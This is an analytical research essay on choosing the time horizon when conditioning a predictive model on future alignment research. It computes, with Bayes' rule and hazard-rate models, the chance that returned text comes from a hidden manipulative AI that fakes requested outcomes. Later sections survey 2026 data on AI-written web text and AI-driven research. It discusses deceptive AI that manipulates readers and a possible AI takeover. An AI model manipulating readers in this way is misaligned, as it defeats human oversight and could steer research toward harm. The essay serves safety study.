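With a horizon of zero, the user is asking about the present, perhaps with something changed. Hubinger and colleagues are agnostic about whether the future or the present is safer or more useful to ask about. Asking about an altered present avoids the dangers that later years add, and it doesn't require a model that can forecast.

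Asking only about the present has its own drawback, which is that a user can't get a model to show abilities that nobody alive today could plausibly have. If the user conditions on a result that is very unlikely now, such as a full solution to alignment, the model may infer that a superintelligence has fooled everyone. It might instead infer that alignment research is further along, which would be much less worrying, but Hubinger and colleagues don't know which inference a model would make. They also note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a great title for an April Fools' post, and a model that considers only the present may well produce that post instead of a real textbook.

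## Why can a date be too near?

When the date is the only condition, a nearer year is always safer, because it leaves less time for a manipulative AI to appear. A nearer date can be less safe when the user also asks for an achievement, such as a full solution to alignment. People are very unlikely to fully solve alignment by next month, so a predictor conditioned on that solution may assign more probability to a hidden AI being behind it than to people having made that much progress in a month.

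Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a full solution one year from now. A predictor might assign the highest probability to a deceptive AI having produced it to manipulate whoever is asking. They admit that this may seem far-fetched, but a solution within a year by the normal route is also very improbable, and the prediction depends on which of the two is more likely. Asking for a full solution so soon could raise the probability of an AI author by more than the short horizon lowers it.

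### A hard result as evidence of an AI

A real example of a hard result with an AI behind it came from mathematics in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that the steps were valid.

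By the end of 2025, 166 years had passed without a proof, so a rough guess at the chance that people would find one in any given year is 0.6%. If AI had only a 5% chance of finding one in 2026, the probability that a proof from that year involved AI would still be about 90%.

In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a similar question about a famous set of problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2025, the forecast from 230 participants was 38%. They were estimating the chance that the next solution would come from an AI, whenever it came. If they had known it would come within a year, they would probably have given a higher figure, because people solve such problems so rarely.

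In their headlines, Euronews (*AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time*, 2026) credited AI with the Riemann proof, while Williams credited a mathematician. For someone who uses a predictor, the division of credit matters less than whether an AI was trying to manipulate the reader, and nothing suggests that Claude was. A surprising result can therefore be strong evidence that an AI was involved but much weaker evidence that the AI was manipulative.

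### The probability of a natural world

The calculation in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares natural worlds, which contain no manipulative AI, with worlds that contain one. Before the user asks for any outcome, the predicted world has probability n of being natural. The requested outcome has probability c of happening in a natural world, where people might achieve it alone or with the help of harmless AIs.

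Lucassen assumes that a manipulative AI makes whatever users ask for appear with certainty. The outcome then turns up in natural worlds with probability nc, and in worlds with a manipulative AI with probability 1 − n. By Bayes' rule:

P(natural | outcome) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose n is 0.99 and c is 0.1. Out of 1,000 worlds, 990 are natural, and 99 of those contain the outcome. The other 10 worlds have a manipulative AI, and all 10 contain the outcome. A user who asks for the outcome gets text from one of these 109 worlds, and the chance that this world is natural is 99/109, or about 91%. If c is 0.01, only about 10 natural worlds contain the outcome, so the chance falls to about 50%.

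The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99 before the request. Asking for an outcome with natural probability c multiplies these odds by 1/c, which is 10 for a one-in-ten outcome and 100 for a one-in-a-hundred outcome. For a date condition, c is about 1, so the odds are nearly unchanged.

In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn asked why a secret AI takeover should be a more likely explanation of a strange history than people simply happening to do something strange. By the formula, the AI is the more likely explanation if c is below (1 − n)/n, which is about 1% when n is 0.99. People often do things that had a one-in-twenty chance, and a predictor would attribute most of these to people. It would attribute a one-in-a-thousand event to the AI, as long as the AI would have made that particular event happen.

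Details in the request also lower c. Suppose a solution by 2030 has a 10% chance in a natural world, and the user adds that a particular team finds it. If that team would find one solution in five, c falls to 2% and the chance of a natural world falls from 91% to about 66%, although the user may not care which team it is. Lucassen therefore recommends the broadest condition that is enough to produce the wanted result. Specific plans help to estimate how likely something is, but including them in the request adds risk.

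Setting an earlier date makes the condition less likely, just as adding a detail does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, even if the text is identical. They expect that at some point the condition would stop becoming less likely, because the predictor would correctly conclude that the research came from a predictive model like itself. They still consider this dangerous, since the predictor may not assume that the other model is aligned.

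### The baseline probability

Choosing an earlier date can reduce the chance that someone builds a manipulative AI before then, but it doesn't change the chance that one already exists. Hubinger and colleagues describe the predictor's probability that such an AI exists now as a floor on the risk. If that probability is 1%, conditioning on any date carries at least a 1% risk, even when predicting tomorrow's forum posts.

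The predictor may allow for a manipulative AI that exists today even if we are confident that there isn't one. It infers the state of the world from its training data, and a hidden AI might leave no trace there. Lucassen assumes that the real world has no such AI, on the grounds that we have already lost if it does. The relevant n is therefore the chance that the predictor's world is natural given that ours is, which could differ a lot from our own confidence. A predictor with very good information about our world might put n close to 1.

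The baseline chance that a malign AI already exists limits how improbable an outcome the user can ask for. Such an AI can fake an easy result or a hard one, so the worlds in which it fakes the result are equally probable whatever the user asks for. The worlds in which the result occurs naturally become less probable as the request gets harder. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if an outcome is less probable than the baseline, the user should expect the text to come from the malign AI.

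They think the baseline could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor powerful enough to be useful. Uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing might be enough to raise it. If the baseline were 10%, an outcome with a one-in-ten chance would come from a natural world only about 47% of the time, compared with 91% at a baseline of 1%.

Whether a request is too improbable also depends on the predictor's own probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a user who conditions on a nuclear war to slow AI down. If the predictor has an advanced model of international politics in which such a war is extremely unlikely, AI manipulation may become the better explanation. The same could happen with research if, for example, the user gives a solution within five years a 10% chance and the predictor gives it 0.1%. With a baseline of 1% and no other risk, the user would expect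 a 91% chance of a natural world but get about 9%. The user might try to measure the predictor's estimates beforehand, if there is a reliable way to do so.

Developers could lower the baseline itself by training the predictor only on old data and asking it about times up to the present. A model with data up to 2015 would use the probability that a powerful AI existed in 2015, which is presumably tiny. But Hubinger and colleagues expect this predictor to be much less useful, because developers would have to leave out a lot of data and users could no longer ask about the future. If developers instead train on all the data and users ask about an altered past, the model has information that contradicts the request. It might treat the altered past as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence manipulated history.

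### When both chances grow with time

A later date gives people more time to succeed, but it also gives a manipulative AI more time to appear. To see how these effects combine, suppose that the baseline probability is 1% and that the hazard rate for a manipulative AI is 5% a year. The hazard rate is the chance per year that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. After t years, the probability that a manipulative AI exists is

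1 − n = 1 − 0.99 × exp(−0.05t)

Suppose also that the chance of people solving alignment within t years, in a world without a manipulative AI, is

c = 1 − exp(−(t/20)³)

The cube represents research that builds on earlier research. People's chance of success is about 0.04% a year after one year, 4% a year after ten and 15% a year after twenty. All these numbers are made up, and they give the following results:

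| Horizon | Natural world, date condition only | Solution appears in a natural world | Natural world, given a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 77% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 10 years | 60% | 12% | 15% |
| 20 years | 36% | 63% | 27% |
| 30 years | 22% | 97% | 21% |

The chance of a natural world falls with each later year if the model is conditioned only on a date, but if it is also conditioned on an outcome, that chance rises for about 21 years before falling. A user who asks for a solution within one year gets it from a manipulative AI about 99.8% of the time, even though 94% of the worlds one year ahead contain no such AI.

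In the five-year row, 771 of the 1,000 worlds are natural and 229 have a manipulative AI. Only 12 of the natural worlds contain a solution. A user who asks for the forum's posts gets text from any of the 1,000 worlds, most likely ordinary research by people. Asking for a solution instead excludes 759 natural worlds but keeps all 229 worlds with a manipulative AI. Which request is better depends on how much ordinary research is worth compared with the loss from a manipulated text.

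If the user asks for a smaller result that people have an even chance of reaching within five years, the chance of a natural world is about 63%, compared with 77% for a date alone and 5% for a full solution.

Moving the date from ten years to five reduces the chance of a manipulative AI from 40% to 23%. But it reduces people's chance of success much more, from 12% to 1.6%, so the nearer date is worse overall. Hubinger and colleagues note that later dates have a drawback too, because a request then doesn't have to be as improbable to make an AI the more likely author. In this example, a solution is more likely than not to come from a natural world only if its natural chance is above about 30% five years ahead, or about 67% ten years ahead. After about 14 years, no outcome is likely enough, because most worlds already contain a manipulative AI.

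The best date depends heavily on how research makes progress. Suppose a solution could come from a single insight that people are equally likely to have in any year, so that c is 1 − exp(−t/20). People's chance of success within 20 years is still 63%, but much more of it falls in the early years. The chance of a natural world given a solution is then about 44% at one year, 45% at two, 43% at five and 27% at twenty. The best date is only about two years away, and choosing one or five years instead would make very little difference.

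In this second case, the baseline makes a very short horizon bad. Without it, people's chance and the AI's chance would shrink together as the date came closer, and the shortest horizon would be best. In the first case, removing the baseline would raise the one-year figure only from 0.20% to 0.24%, because research that depends on years of earlier work has almost no chance of being finished in one year.

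Another reason the one-year figure is probably too pessimistic is that it leaves out the possibility that alignment research is further along than it seems. A 1% chance that some team has nearly finished a solution without telling anyone would raise the chance of a natural world at one year from 0.2% to about 14%. If humans did produce a solution that early, the most likely explanation would then be that they had already done most of the work.

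### Can an AI meet any condition?

So far, a manipulative AI always produces whatever the user asks for. In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn was struck by how much depends on this assumption. If the AI would produce the outcome only with probability p, the formula becomes

P(natural | outcome) = nc / (nc + p(1 − n))

In the ten-year row, lowering p from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of a natural world from 15% to about 64%, which is higher than the 60% for a date condition alone. The solution is now slight evidence against a manipulative AI, because people would have a 12% chance of producing it and the AI only a 10% chance. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that users can safely ask for less probable outcomes if the AI is less certain to match the request.

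Several things could put p below 1. In the ten-year row, some of the AIs appear only in the last few months and may have too little time or power to stage a solution to alignment. Others may have no interest in the people who read predictions, or may not know what those people ask for.

Jermyn suggested that the user make the request harder to guess by listing ten strategies that would all work and choosing one at random. An AI that knew the list but not the choice could only guess among the ten, so p would be at most 0.1. Jermyn also imagined a longer list, with the user choosing one of 1,000 weather patterns that would each push the politics of the predicted world in a useful direction.

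Lucassen answered with an example. Suppose a helpful event has a one-in-four chance of happening naturally. Asking for it multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by four. Now suppose there are four such events, only one of which can happen, and the user asks for one at random. The AI also has a one-in-four chance of having arranged the one the user picked, so the request is no evidence of an AI. But the user gains nothing by asking, because the four events cover every possibility and one of them would have happened anyway.

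If each of the four events has a one-in-eight chance instead, there is a 50% chance that none of them happens. The event the user picks at random now has a one-in-eight chance of happening in a natural world and a one-in-four chance in a world with a manipulative AI, so conditioning on it doubles the odds of a manipulative AI. Conditioning on any one of the four events happening also doubles the odds, because the chance of that in a natural world is 50%.

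The result is the same for any number of equally likely, mutually exclusive events. With k events, each with natural chance c, an AI that has to guess which one will be requested succeeds with probability 1/k, so the odds of a manipulative AI grow by a factor of 1/(kc). Asking only that one of the k events happens gives the same factor, because the natural chance of that is kc. If the events can happen together, randomizing may help even less, because a capable AI could arrange all of them and be certain to match the request.

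Jermyn accepted the argument and took it to mean that users should ask for the least specific condition that achieves their goal. Lucassen agreed, but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random conditions, since they might still help in more complicated situations.

Randomizing also does little to hide the most important part of the request. A user can vary the weather, the funding or the names of the researchers, but every version still asks for good alignment research, and an AI that wants to influence these users can easily guess that. The more promising ways to lower p involve conditions that an AI can't control.

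Hubinger and colleagues discuss one such condition when addressing a different problem, self-fulfilling predictions. People could commit to ignoring a predictor's output if a true random number generator gives a certain number, and the user could then condition on that number. No AI can influence a truly random number, so that number should be no more likely in a world with a manipulative AI than in one without. But the user can condition only on an observation of the number, and the predictor may assign some probability to an AI having hacked the generator or deceived people about whether it was random.

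The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose might reduce this difficulty, because it would separate established facts from people's claims. A user could in principle condition on a solution to alignment being correct, rather than on respected experts having endorsed it. A convincing fake from an AI would then no longer satisfy the request. But an AI might still solve the problem, and a powerful one could probably do so much faster than people, so a correct solution next month would still be strong evidence that an AI wrote it.

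## How can the best horizon be calculated?

The best horizon depends on how quickly simulation risk rises as timeout risk falls. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a framework for comparing the two risks and works through an example with dates, but it doesn't calculate a best horizon. Nobody seems to have published such a calculation since, though it would take only a little more work.

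### Trading a large risk for a small one

Suppose timeout risk is 80%, simulation risk is 1%, and the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.20 × 0.99, or about 20%. A more ambitious request adds ten percentage points to simulation risk and subtracts ten from timeout risk, so the chance of success rises to 0.30 × 0.89, or about 27%. If both risks were already 50%, the same trade would lower the chance of success from 25% to 24%.

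The trade works in the first case because a danger only matters if nothing else has already gone wrong. When timeout risk is 80%, four out of five manipulated texts cause harm in worlds that would have run out of time anyway. Lucassen concludes that people should keep making these point-for-point trades until the two risks are equal.

In their account of this model, Hubinger and colleagues also include the danger that the predictor does harm in some other way. It might secretly be an agent with aims of its own, or the human researchers it predicts might give disastrous advice. If this danger is about the same at every horizon, it lowers the chance of success by the same proportion at each, so it doesn't change which horizon is best. It may still be a reason not to use the predictor at all. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on part of this danger, the probability that training selects a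 dangerous predictor, and argue that the bound should be small in practice. Their theorem is about the predictor rather than the AIs in the worlds it predicts, so a user can't use it to choose which year to ask for.

### When predicting a success beats attempting it

Suppose somebody has a plan for solving alignment that would work with probability c. They could carry it out, or they could condition a predictor on the plan having worked and read the solution. As before, n is the probability that the predicted world is natural when the user asks for no particular outcome, and a manipulative AI fakes any outcome the user asks for. Assume also that an honest text guarantees success and a manipulated one guarantees failure. Predicting is then the better choice if

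nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c

Dividing by c and rearranging gives

n > 1 / (2 − c)

Predicting a plan's success is better than trying the plan only if n is above 50% for a nearly hopeless plan, 67% for a plan with a 50% chance of working, and 91% for a plan with a 90% chance. The threshold rises because a better plan leaves less to gain from prediction. For a plan with a 10% chance, prediction raises the chance to 91% when n is 99%, but only to 13% when n is 60%. When n is 50%, prediction lowers the chance to 9%.

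In 2022, Lucassen thought we were probably in the region where predicting is the better option, unless somebody came up with a really good plan or developers had to train on such recent data that n fell below 50%.

The threshold is too low in one respect, because it ignores the chance that an honest solution fails when somebody uses it in the real world. If an honest text leads to success with probability d, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + d − c). For a 10% plan and a d of 50%, n has to be above 71% rather than 53%.

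In another respect, the threshold is too strict, because a plan that would be terrible to carry out can still produce a written solution. In Hubinger and colleagues' nuclear war example, the surviving researchers might finish the theory of alignment with no way to use it, but people in our world could use it. The threshold also falls if a manipulative AI produces the requested outcome only with probability p. It is then p/(1 − c + p), which is 10% when p and c are both 10%.

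Lucassen also gives a lower limit on the probability of a condition. The user should never condition on an event whose probability is below the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. If n is 99%, the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99. If the user's best alternative has an even chance of success, its odds are 1, so the condition needs a probability of at least 1%. If the alternative has an 80% chance, its odds are 4, and the minimum rises to 4%. Each useful prediction improves the user's chance of succeeding with what they already have, so the limit rises until no further request is worth making. Lucassen adds that anyone working close to the limit would need extraordinary confidence in their forecasts.

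For a plan with two steps, the user also has to decide whether to predict both at once. Suppose n is 90%, one step has a 90% chance of success, and the other has a 10% chance. Predicting both together succeeds 45% of the time, predicting them separately 42%, carrying out the easy step and predicting the hard one 43%, and carrying out both 9%. If each step has only a 10% chance, predicting them separately succeeds 22% of the time. Predicting them together succeeds only 8% of the time, because the combined condition has a probability of 1% and a manipulative AI is by far the most likely explanation for it. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that each prediction carries its own independent risk.

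### Alignment in 35 years and AGI in 25

Fixed probabilities don't suit a problem that depends on timing, so Lucassen uses a different example for timeout risk. In it, researchers must solve alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of people. They expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect AGI in 25. Both dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 years.

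If the two dates are independent, the gap between them is also normally distributed, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. Alignment comes first in about 7.9% of cases. If predicted research saves five years, the average gap shrinks to five years and the chance rises to 24%. If it saves ten years, the chance is 50%.

By these figures, going from five years saved to ten roughly doubles the chance of being in time, so it is worth an added simulation risk of up to 52%. Going from 20 years to 25 raises the chance only from 92% to 98%, so it is worth an added risk of at most 6%.

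Lucassen leaves the example there, without putting a figure on the simulation risk. The following extension is not in the post. Suppose that reading t years ahead saves t real years, that any AGI in the predicted world before then is fatal to the reader, and that its arrival date there has the same distribution as the real date but is independent of it. The chance of success is then

Φ((t − 10)/7.1) × Φ((25 − t)/5)

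where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The left-hand factor is the chance that alignment comes in time, and the other is the chance that the predicted world has no AGI yet.

| Years ahead | Alignment in time, given an honest text | No AGI in the predicted world | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 100% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 24% | 100% | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
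| 15 | 76% | 98% | 74% |
| 18 | 87% | 92% | 80% |
| 20 | 92% | 84% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 50% | 49% |

The chance of success peaks near 80% at about 18 years. Predicting up to ten years ahead adds little risk, because AGI is very unlikely to arrive that soon. By 25 years, the text is as likely as not to come from a world with AGI. Choosing 15 or 20 years instead of 18 would lower the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

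The peak depends on each predicted year of research saving a full year of real work. If it saves only six months, perhaps because researchers need time to absorb what they read, the best horizon is about 20 years and the chance of success there is only 42%. When predicted research saves less time, it is worth looking slightly further ahead, but the benefit is much smaller.

### A rule for requests that fix only a date

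The example has a safe period because its forecast almost rules out AGI in the next ten years. Someone who thinks a manipulative AI could appear in any year needs a different model. The simplest one uses a constant hazard rate h, so that the chance of a natural world after T years is e^(−hT). Suppose each year of predicted research is worth b, and a manipulated text costs the user L. The expected value of asking for text from T years ahead is

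V(T) = e^(−hT) × bT − (1 − e^(−hT)) × L

Moving the date one year later adds research worth b if the text is honest. It also adds a chance of about h that the user loses the research they would have received, worth bT, and suffers the loss L as well. The extra year is worthwhile as long as b is greater than h(bT + L). Setting the two sides equal gives the best horizon:

T = 1/h − L/b

The term 1/h is the average wait for a manipulative AI, and L/b is the loss measured in years of research. If the hazard rate is 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years. If a manipulated text does as much harm as 40 years of research does good, the best horizon is 10 years. If the result is zero or less, the user should not ask at all.

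| Hazard rate | Loss worth 5 years of research | Loss worth 10 years | Loss worth 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 95 years | 90 years | 60 years |
| 2% a year | 45 years | 40 years | 10 years |
| 5% a year | 15 years | 10 years | Don't ask |
| 10% a year | 5 years | Don't ask | Don't ask |

Even if a manipulated text does no harm beyond the missing research, so that L is zero, the best horizon is at most 1/h. At a horizon of 1/h, the chance of a manipulated text is 63%, whatever the hazard rate.

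Even the best horizon may be hardly worth using. If the hazard rate is 2% per year and a manipulated text causes a loss equal to 40 years of research, the best horizon is 10 years. A request for text from that far ahead has an 18% chance of returning a manipulated text, and its expected value is less than one year of research.

The baseline probability doesn't appear in the rule because it lowers the chance of an honest text by the same proportion at every date, which leaves the best date unchanged. But it does affect whether asking is worthwhile. In the ten-year example, any baseline above about 2.3% makes the expected value negative.

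The published result most similar to this rule comes from economics. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant chance each year of killing everyone. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption, each year of growth adds the same amount of wellbeing, just as each year of research adds b in the rule above. The best length of time has the same form as that rule, 1/δ − ū/g, where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and ū is the value of being alive at today's consumption.

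Jones sets ū at 6 because Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should run the AI for 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is about one in three. With a yearly risk of 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures, but they show how sensitive a rule of this kind is to the hazard rate, and nobody can estimate the hazard rate of manipulative AI closely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

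### When later research is worth less, or more

The rule assumes that the tenth year of research is worth as much as the first. In Jones's model, with the same 1% risk, the best time falls from 40 years to 4.5 under a standard assumption about how much less extra consumption matters to people as they get richer.

Predicted research could behave in a similar way if the early posts contain most of the ideas that today's researchers can use. Suppose its total value starts growing at b a year, but slows down and never exceeds 10b. With a hazard rate of 2% and a loss worth 10 years of research, the best horizon is about 11 years instead of 40. If the loss is worth 40 years of research, the best horizon is less than two years instead of 10.

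Research might instead be worth little until somebody finishes it. Suppose that a solution to alignment needs 15 more years and that anything earlier is useless. The user should then ask for text from 15 years ahead or not ask, because text from a nearer date carries risk and has no benefit. At a hazard rate of 2% per year, the text has a 74% chance of being honest, so asking is worthwhile if the solution is worth more than about 35% of the loss from dishonest text.

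Intermediate results in alignment are probably worth something, because other researchers can build on them, so the real situation is likely to be somewhere between these cases. But at the same hazard rate, the best horizons for these cases differ by more than a decade. A user would therefore need some idea of how the value of the research grows, as well as how soon a dangerous AI might appear.

### Risk that compounds and risk that levels off

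A constant hazard rate implies that the danger never ends. If a manipulative AI has a 2% chance of appearing each year, one will almost certainly exist after a few centuries. But the first very powerful AI might settle the outcome permanently, either because it is misaligned and takes control or because it is aligned and prevents anyone from building a manipulative one later. In that case, the probability that a manipulative AI exists rises until the first very powerful AI arrives and then levels off.

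To compare the two patterns, suppose that the first very powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year and a 10% chance of being manipulative. The yearly risk starts at 20% × 10% = 2%, as in the constant case, but the total risk never exceeds 10%. The loss from a manipulated text again equals 40 years of research.

| Horizon | Chance of manipulation, constant 2% | Value in years of research | Chance of manipulation, settled once | Value in years of research |
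|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 0.7 | 6% | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 18% | 0.9 | 9% | 5.7 |
| 20 years | 33% | 0.2 | 10% | 14 |
| 50 years | 63% | −6.9 | 10% | 41 |

With a constant hazard rate, the best horizon is ten years. If whether AI runs the world is settled once, there is no best horizon, because after the first few decades each extra year adds research and almost no risk. A larger loss from a manipulated text can make an intermediate horizon the worst choice. With a loss equal to 100 years of research, a request for 5 years ahead has a negative value in this model and a request for 20 years ahead has a positive one, because the 5-year request already carries most of the risk but yields little of the research.

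If the value of research also has a ceiling, the choice is whether to ask for research at all. A 10% risk is worth taking when the research is worth more than a ninth of the loss. Jones gets a similar yes-or-no answer in another version of the model, where society faces the whole risk when it adopts AI. The highest acceptable risk in that version is about 35% when wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, and 4.9% when the value of extra consumption falls faster.

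*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes between risk that depends on the technology a civilization has at a given time and risk that comes from developing new technology. With the first kind, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total, so the yearly risk has to fall toward zero. For example, if it starts at 5% and halves every five years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 70%. If it stays at 5%, the chance of getting through just 50 years is 8%.

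Risk from developing new technology doesn't have to level off either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss models in which each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of disaster. If each generation of AI has an independent 10% chance of producing a manipulative one, the chance of getting at least one within five generations is 41%. The risk levels off only if one good outcome protects every later year, which is possible but a strong assumption to rely on when choosing a distant date.

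### What the loss should include

If a manipulated text could end humanity, some people would put no upper limit on L. Humanity may also end if nobody asks, so they should count an unlimited loss on both sides of the comparison. If they count it only on the side of asking, the rule implies that they should never ask, however small the hazard rate. Bostrom (2026) makes a similar point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* about when to launch a superintelligence. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. Choosing a prediction date is a different decision, but it also requires counting the danger of doing nothing.

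The way out is to measure research and loss in the same units. Suppose the real chance of catastrophe is R, each year of predicted research lowers it by r, and a manipulated text makes catastrophe certain. The loss is then the chance of survival the user already had, 1 − R, so the rule becomes

T = 1/h − (1 − R)/r

The value of humanity's future doesn't affect the best horizon, because it multiplies the gain and the loss alike. If the real risk is 60%, each year of research lowers it by three percentage points and the hazard rate is 4%, the best horizon is 25 − 13.3, or about 12 years. This raises the chance of survival from 40% to 47%. If the real risk is 20% and everything else is the same, the rule gives 25 − 26.7, which is negative, so the user shouldn't ask. Prediction is therefore worth more to people who are already in serious danger, which is another form of Lucassen's advice about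 trading risks.

Common units also matter in Jones. In a case where AI brings unlimited wealth, giving more weight to future generations lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 7% to 3%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives and extinction are both counted in years of life.

Measuring everything as a chance of survival also weakens the case for very distant dates. If one powerful AI decides whether disaster happens, and the chance of disaster is the same in both worlds, a text from after the outcome is decided can't raise the user's chance of success. The table's large gains at 50 years depend on a loss that leaves this out, and they disappear when the research is meant to prevent the same disaster. The user gains only by choosing a date before most of the risk arrives.

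### Correlation between the real and predicted worlds

The calculations so far mostly treat the real and predicted dangers as independent. These dangers are probably correlated, since a good predictor bases the future it predicts on the facts of our world. The correlation seems to make prediction less useful, and Hubinger and colleagues' objection that the method works only where things were already going well depends on it.

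In the 35 and 25 year example, correlation helps. If AGI always arrives in the same year in both worlds, the chance of success at an 18-year horizon rises from 80% to about 84%. Suppose alignment takes 35 years and AGI arrives in year 25 in both worlds. The 18-year prediction ends seven years before AGI, and researchers finish the remaining work in year 17, eight years before AGI. If AGI arrives in year 15 instead, the text is manipulated, but an honest text would also have come too late, because researchers would still have needed 17 years. The two failures occur in the same cases, so fewer cases fail in total. Correlation makes the method fail only if the prediction has to cover the dangerous years.

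Averaging over possible hazard rates can exaggerate the benefit of a distant date. Suppose a user thinks the rate is either zero or 10% a year, with equal probability. The chance of an honest text from 20 years ahead is then 57%, compared with 37% if the rate is certainly 5%. But if the rate is zero in the predicted world, it's probably close to zero in ours, and in that case people need the research least.

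The models also treat every request as the only one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that when people act on predictions in unusual ways, their actions become evidence that something strange is going on, which slightly raises the probability a later predictor gives to a manipulative AI, even if the real explanation is harmless. They recommend taking a few actions with broad effects rather than many with narrow ones. A higher baseline wouldn't change the best horizon under the rule, but in the earlier example with a best horizon of ten years, a rise from 1% to 3% would make asking a mistake.

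## What do the forecasts and measurements of 2026 imply?

The choice of horizon depends on when AIs will write most advanced research and when a misaligned AI could shape that research to influence its readers. There are good measurements of progress toward the first point, though they differ on how far along we are. For the second, there are only incident reports and expert opinions.

### How much text do AIs already write?

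*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and combined two AI-text detectors, correcting for their errors. It used pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, and texts of known origin to measure how often they missed AI writing.

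The share of archived pages that contain AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. At the current rate, half of all pages would contain AI text by late 2029. But AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. In the most central group of sites, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, the share was 11.6%, and it was also low on .edu and .gov sites. These figures count every page in the archive, including old ones. A predictor asked for next year's posts would produce only new text, so the relevant share could be higher.

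AIs also help decide which research gets published. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the official reviews for the 2026 ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which makes a detector of AI-written text. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that the share of ICLR reviews classified as AI-written rose every year from 2022 to 2025. Its detector correctly classified all 320 reviews from 2021 that were used to train it, but its accuracy on training data is a poor guide to how often it misclassifies later reviews.

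The figures closest to the running example come from LessWrong, a larger forum that also carries the Alignment Forum's posts. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, ran Pangram's detector on 160 LessWrong posts from each of several years, half of them by new users. In 2026 it flagged 74% of the new users' submissions and 6% of the established users' posts, compared with 16% and 3% in 2024. The detector flagged none of 1,226 passages written before 2020, so false alarms are probably rare. There is no similar check on how much AI text it missed. The 6% figure also represents only about five of 80 posts.

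LessWrong also uses this detector to enforce its rules on AI writing, especially for new users. A predictor asked for the site's posts would predict the posts that pass moderation, which should contain less AI text than the submissions do. The remaining AI text would be the kind that the detector misses.

### How much research do AIs already do?

A detector measures wording, so it can't show who had the ideas. Either a person or an AI can write up a result that the other found. NeurIPS (2026), another leading machine learning conference, required papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written. The track's chairs warned that AI-generated text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant.

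AI can already carry out some research projects from start to finish. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), the developers of AI Scientist-v2 reported that the system could form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results on its own. One of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold for human authors at an ICLR workshop. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a far harder result, but a mathematician worked with the AI on it.

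The best evidence on AI research itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

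Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A LessWrong user replotted the public data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well.

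According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

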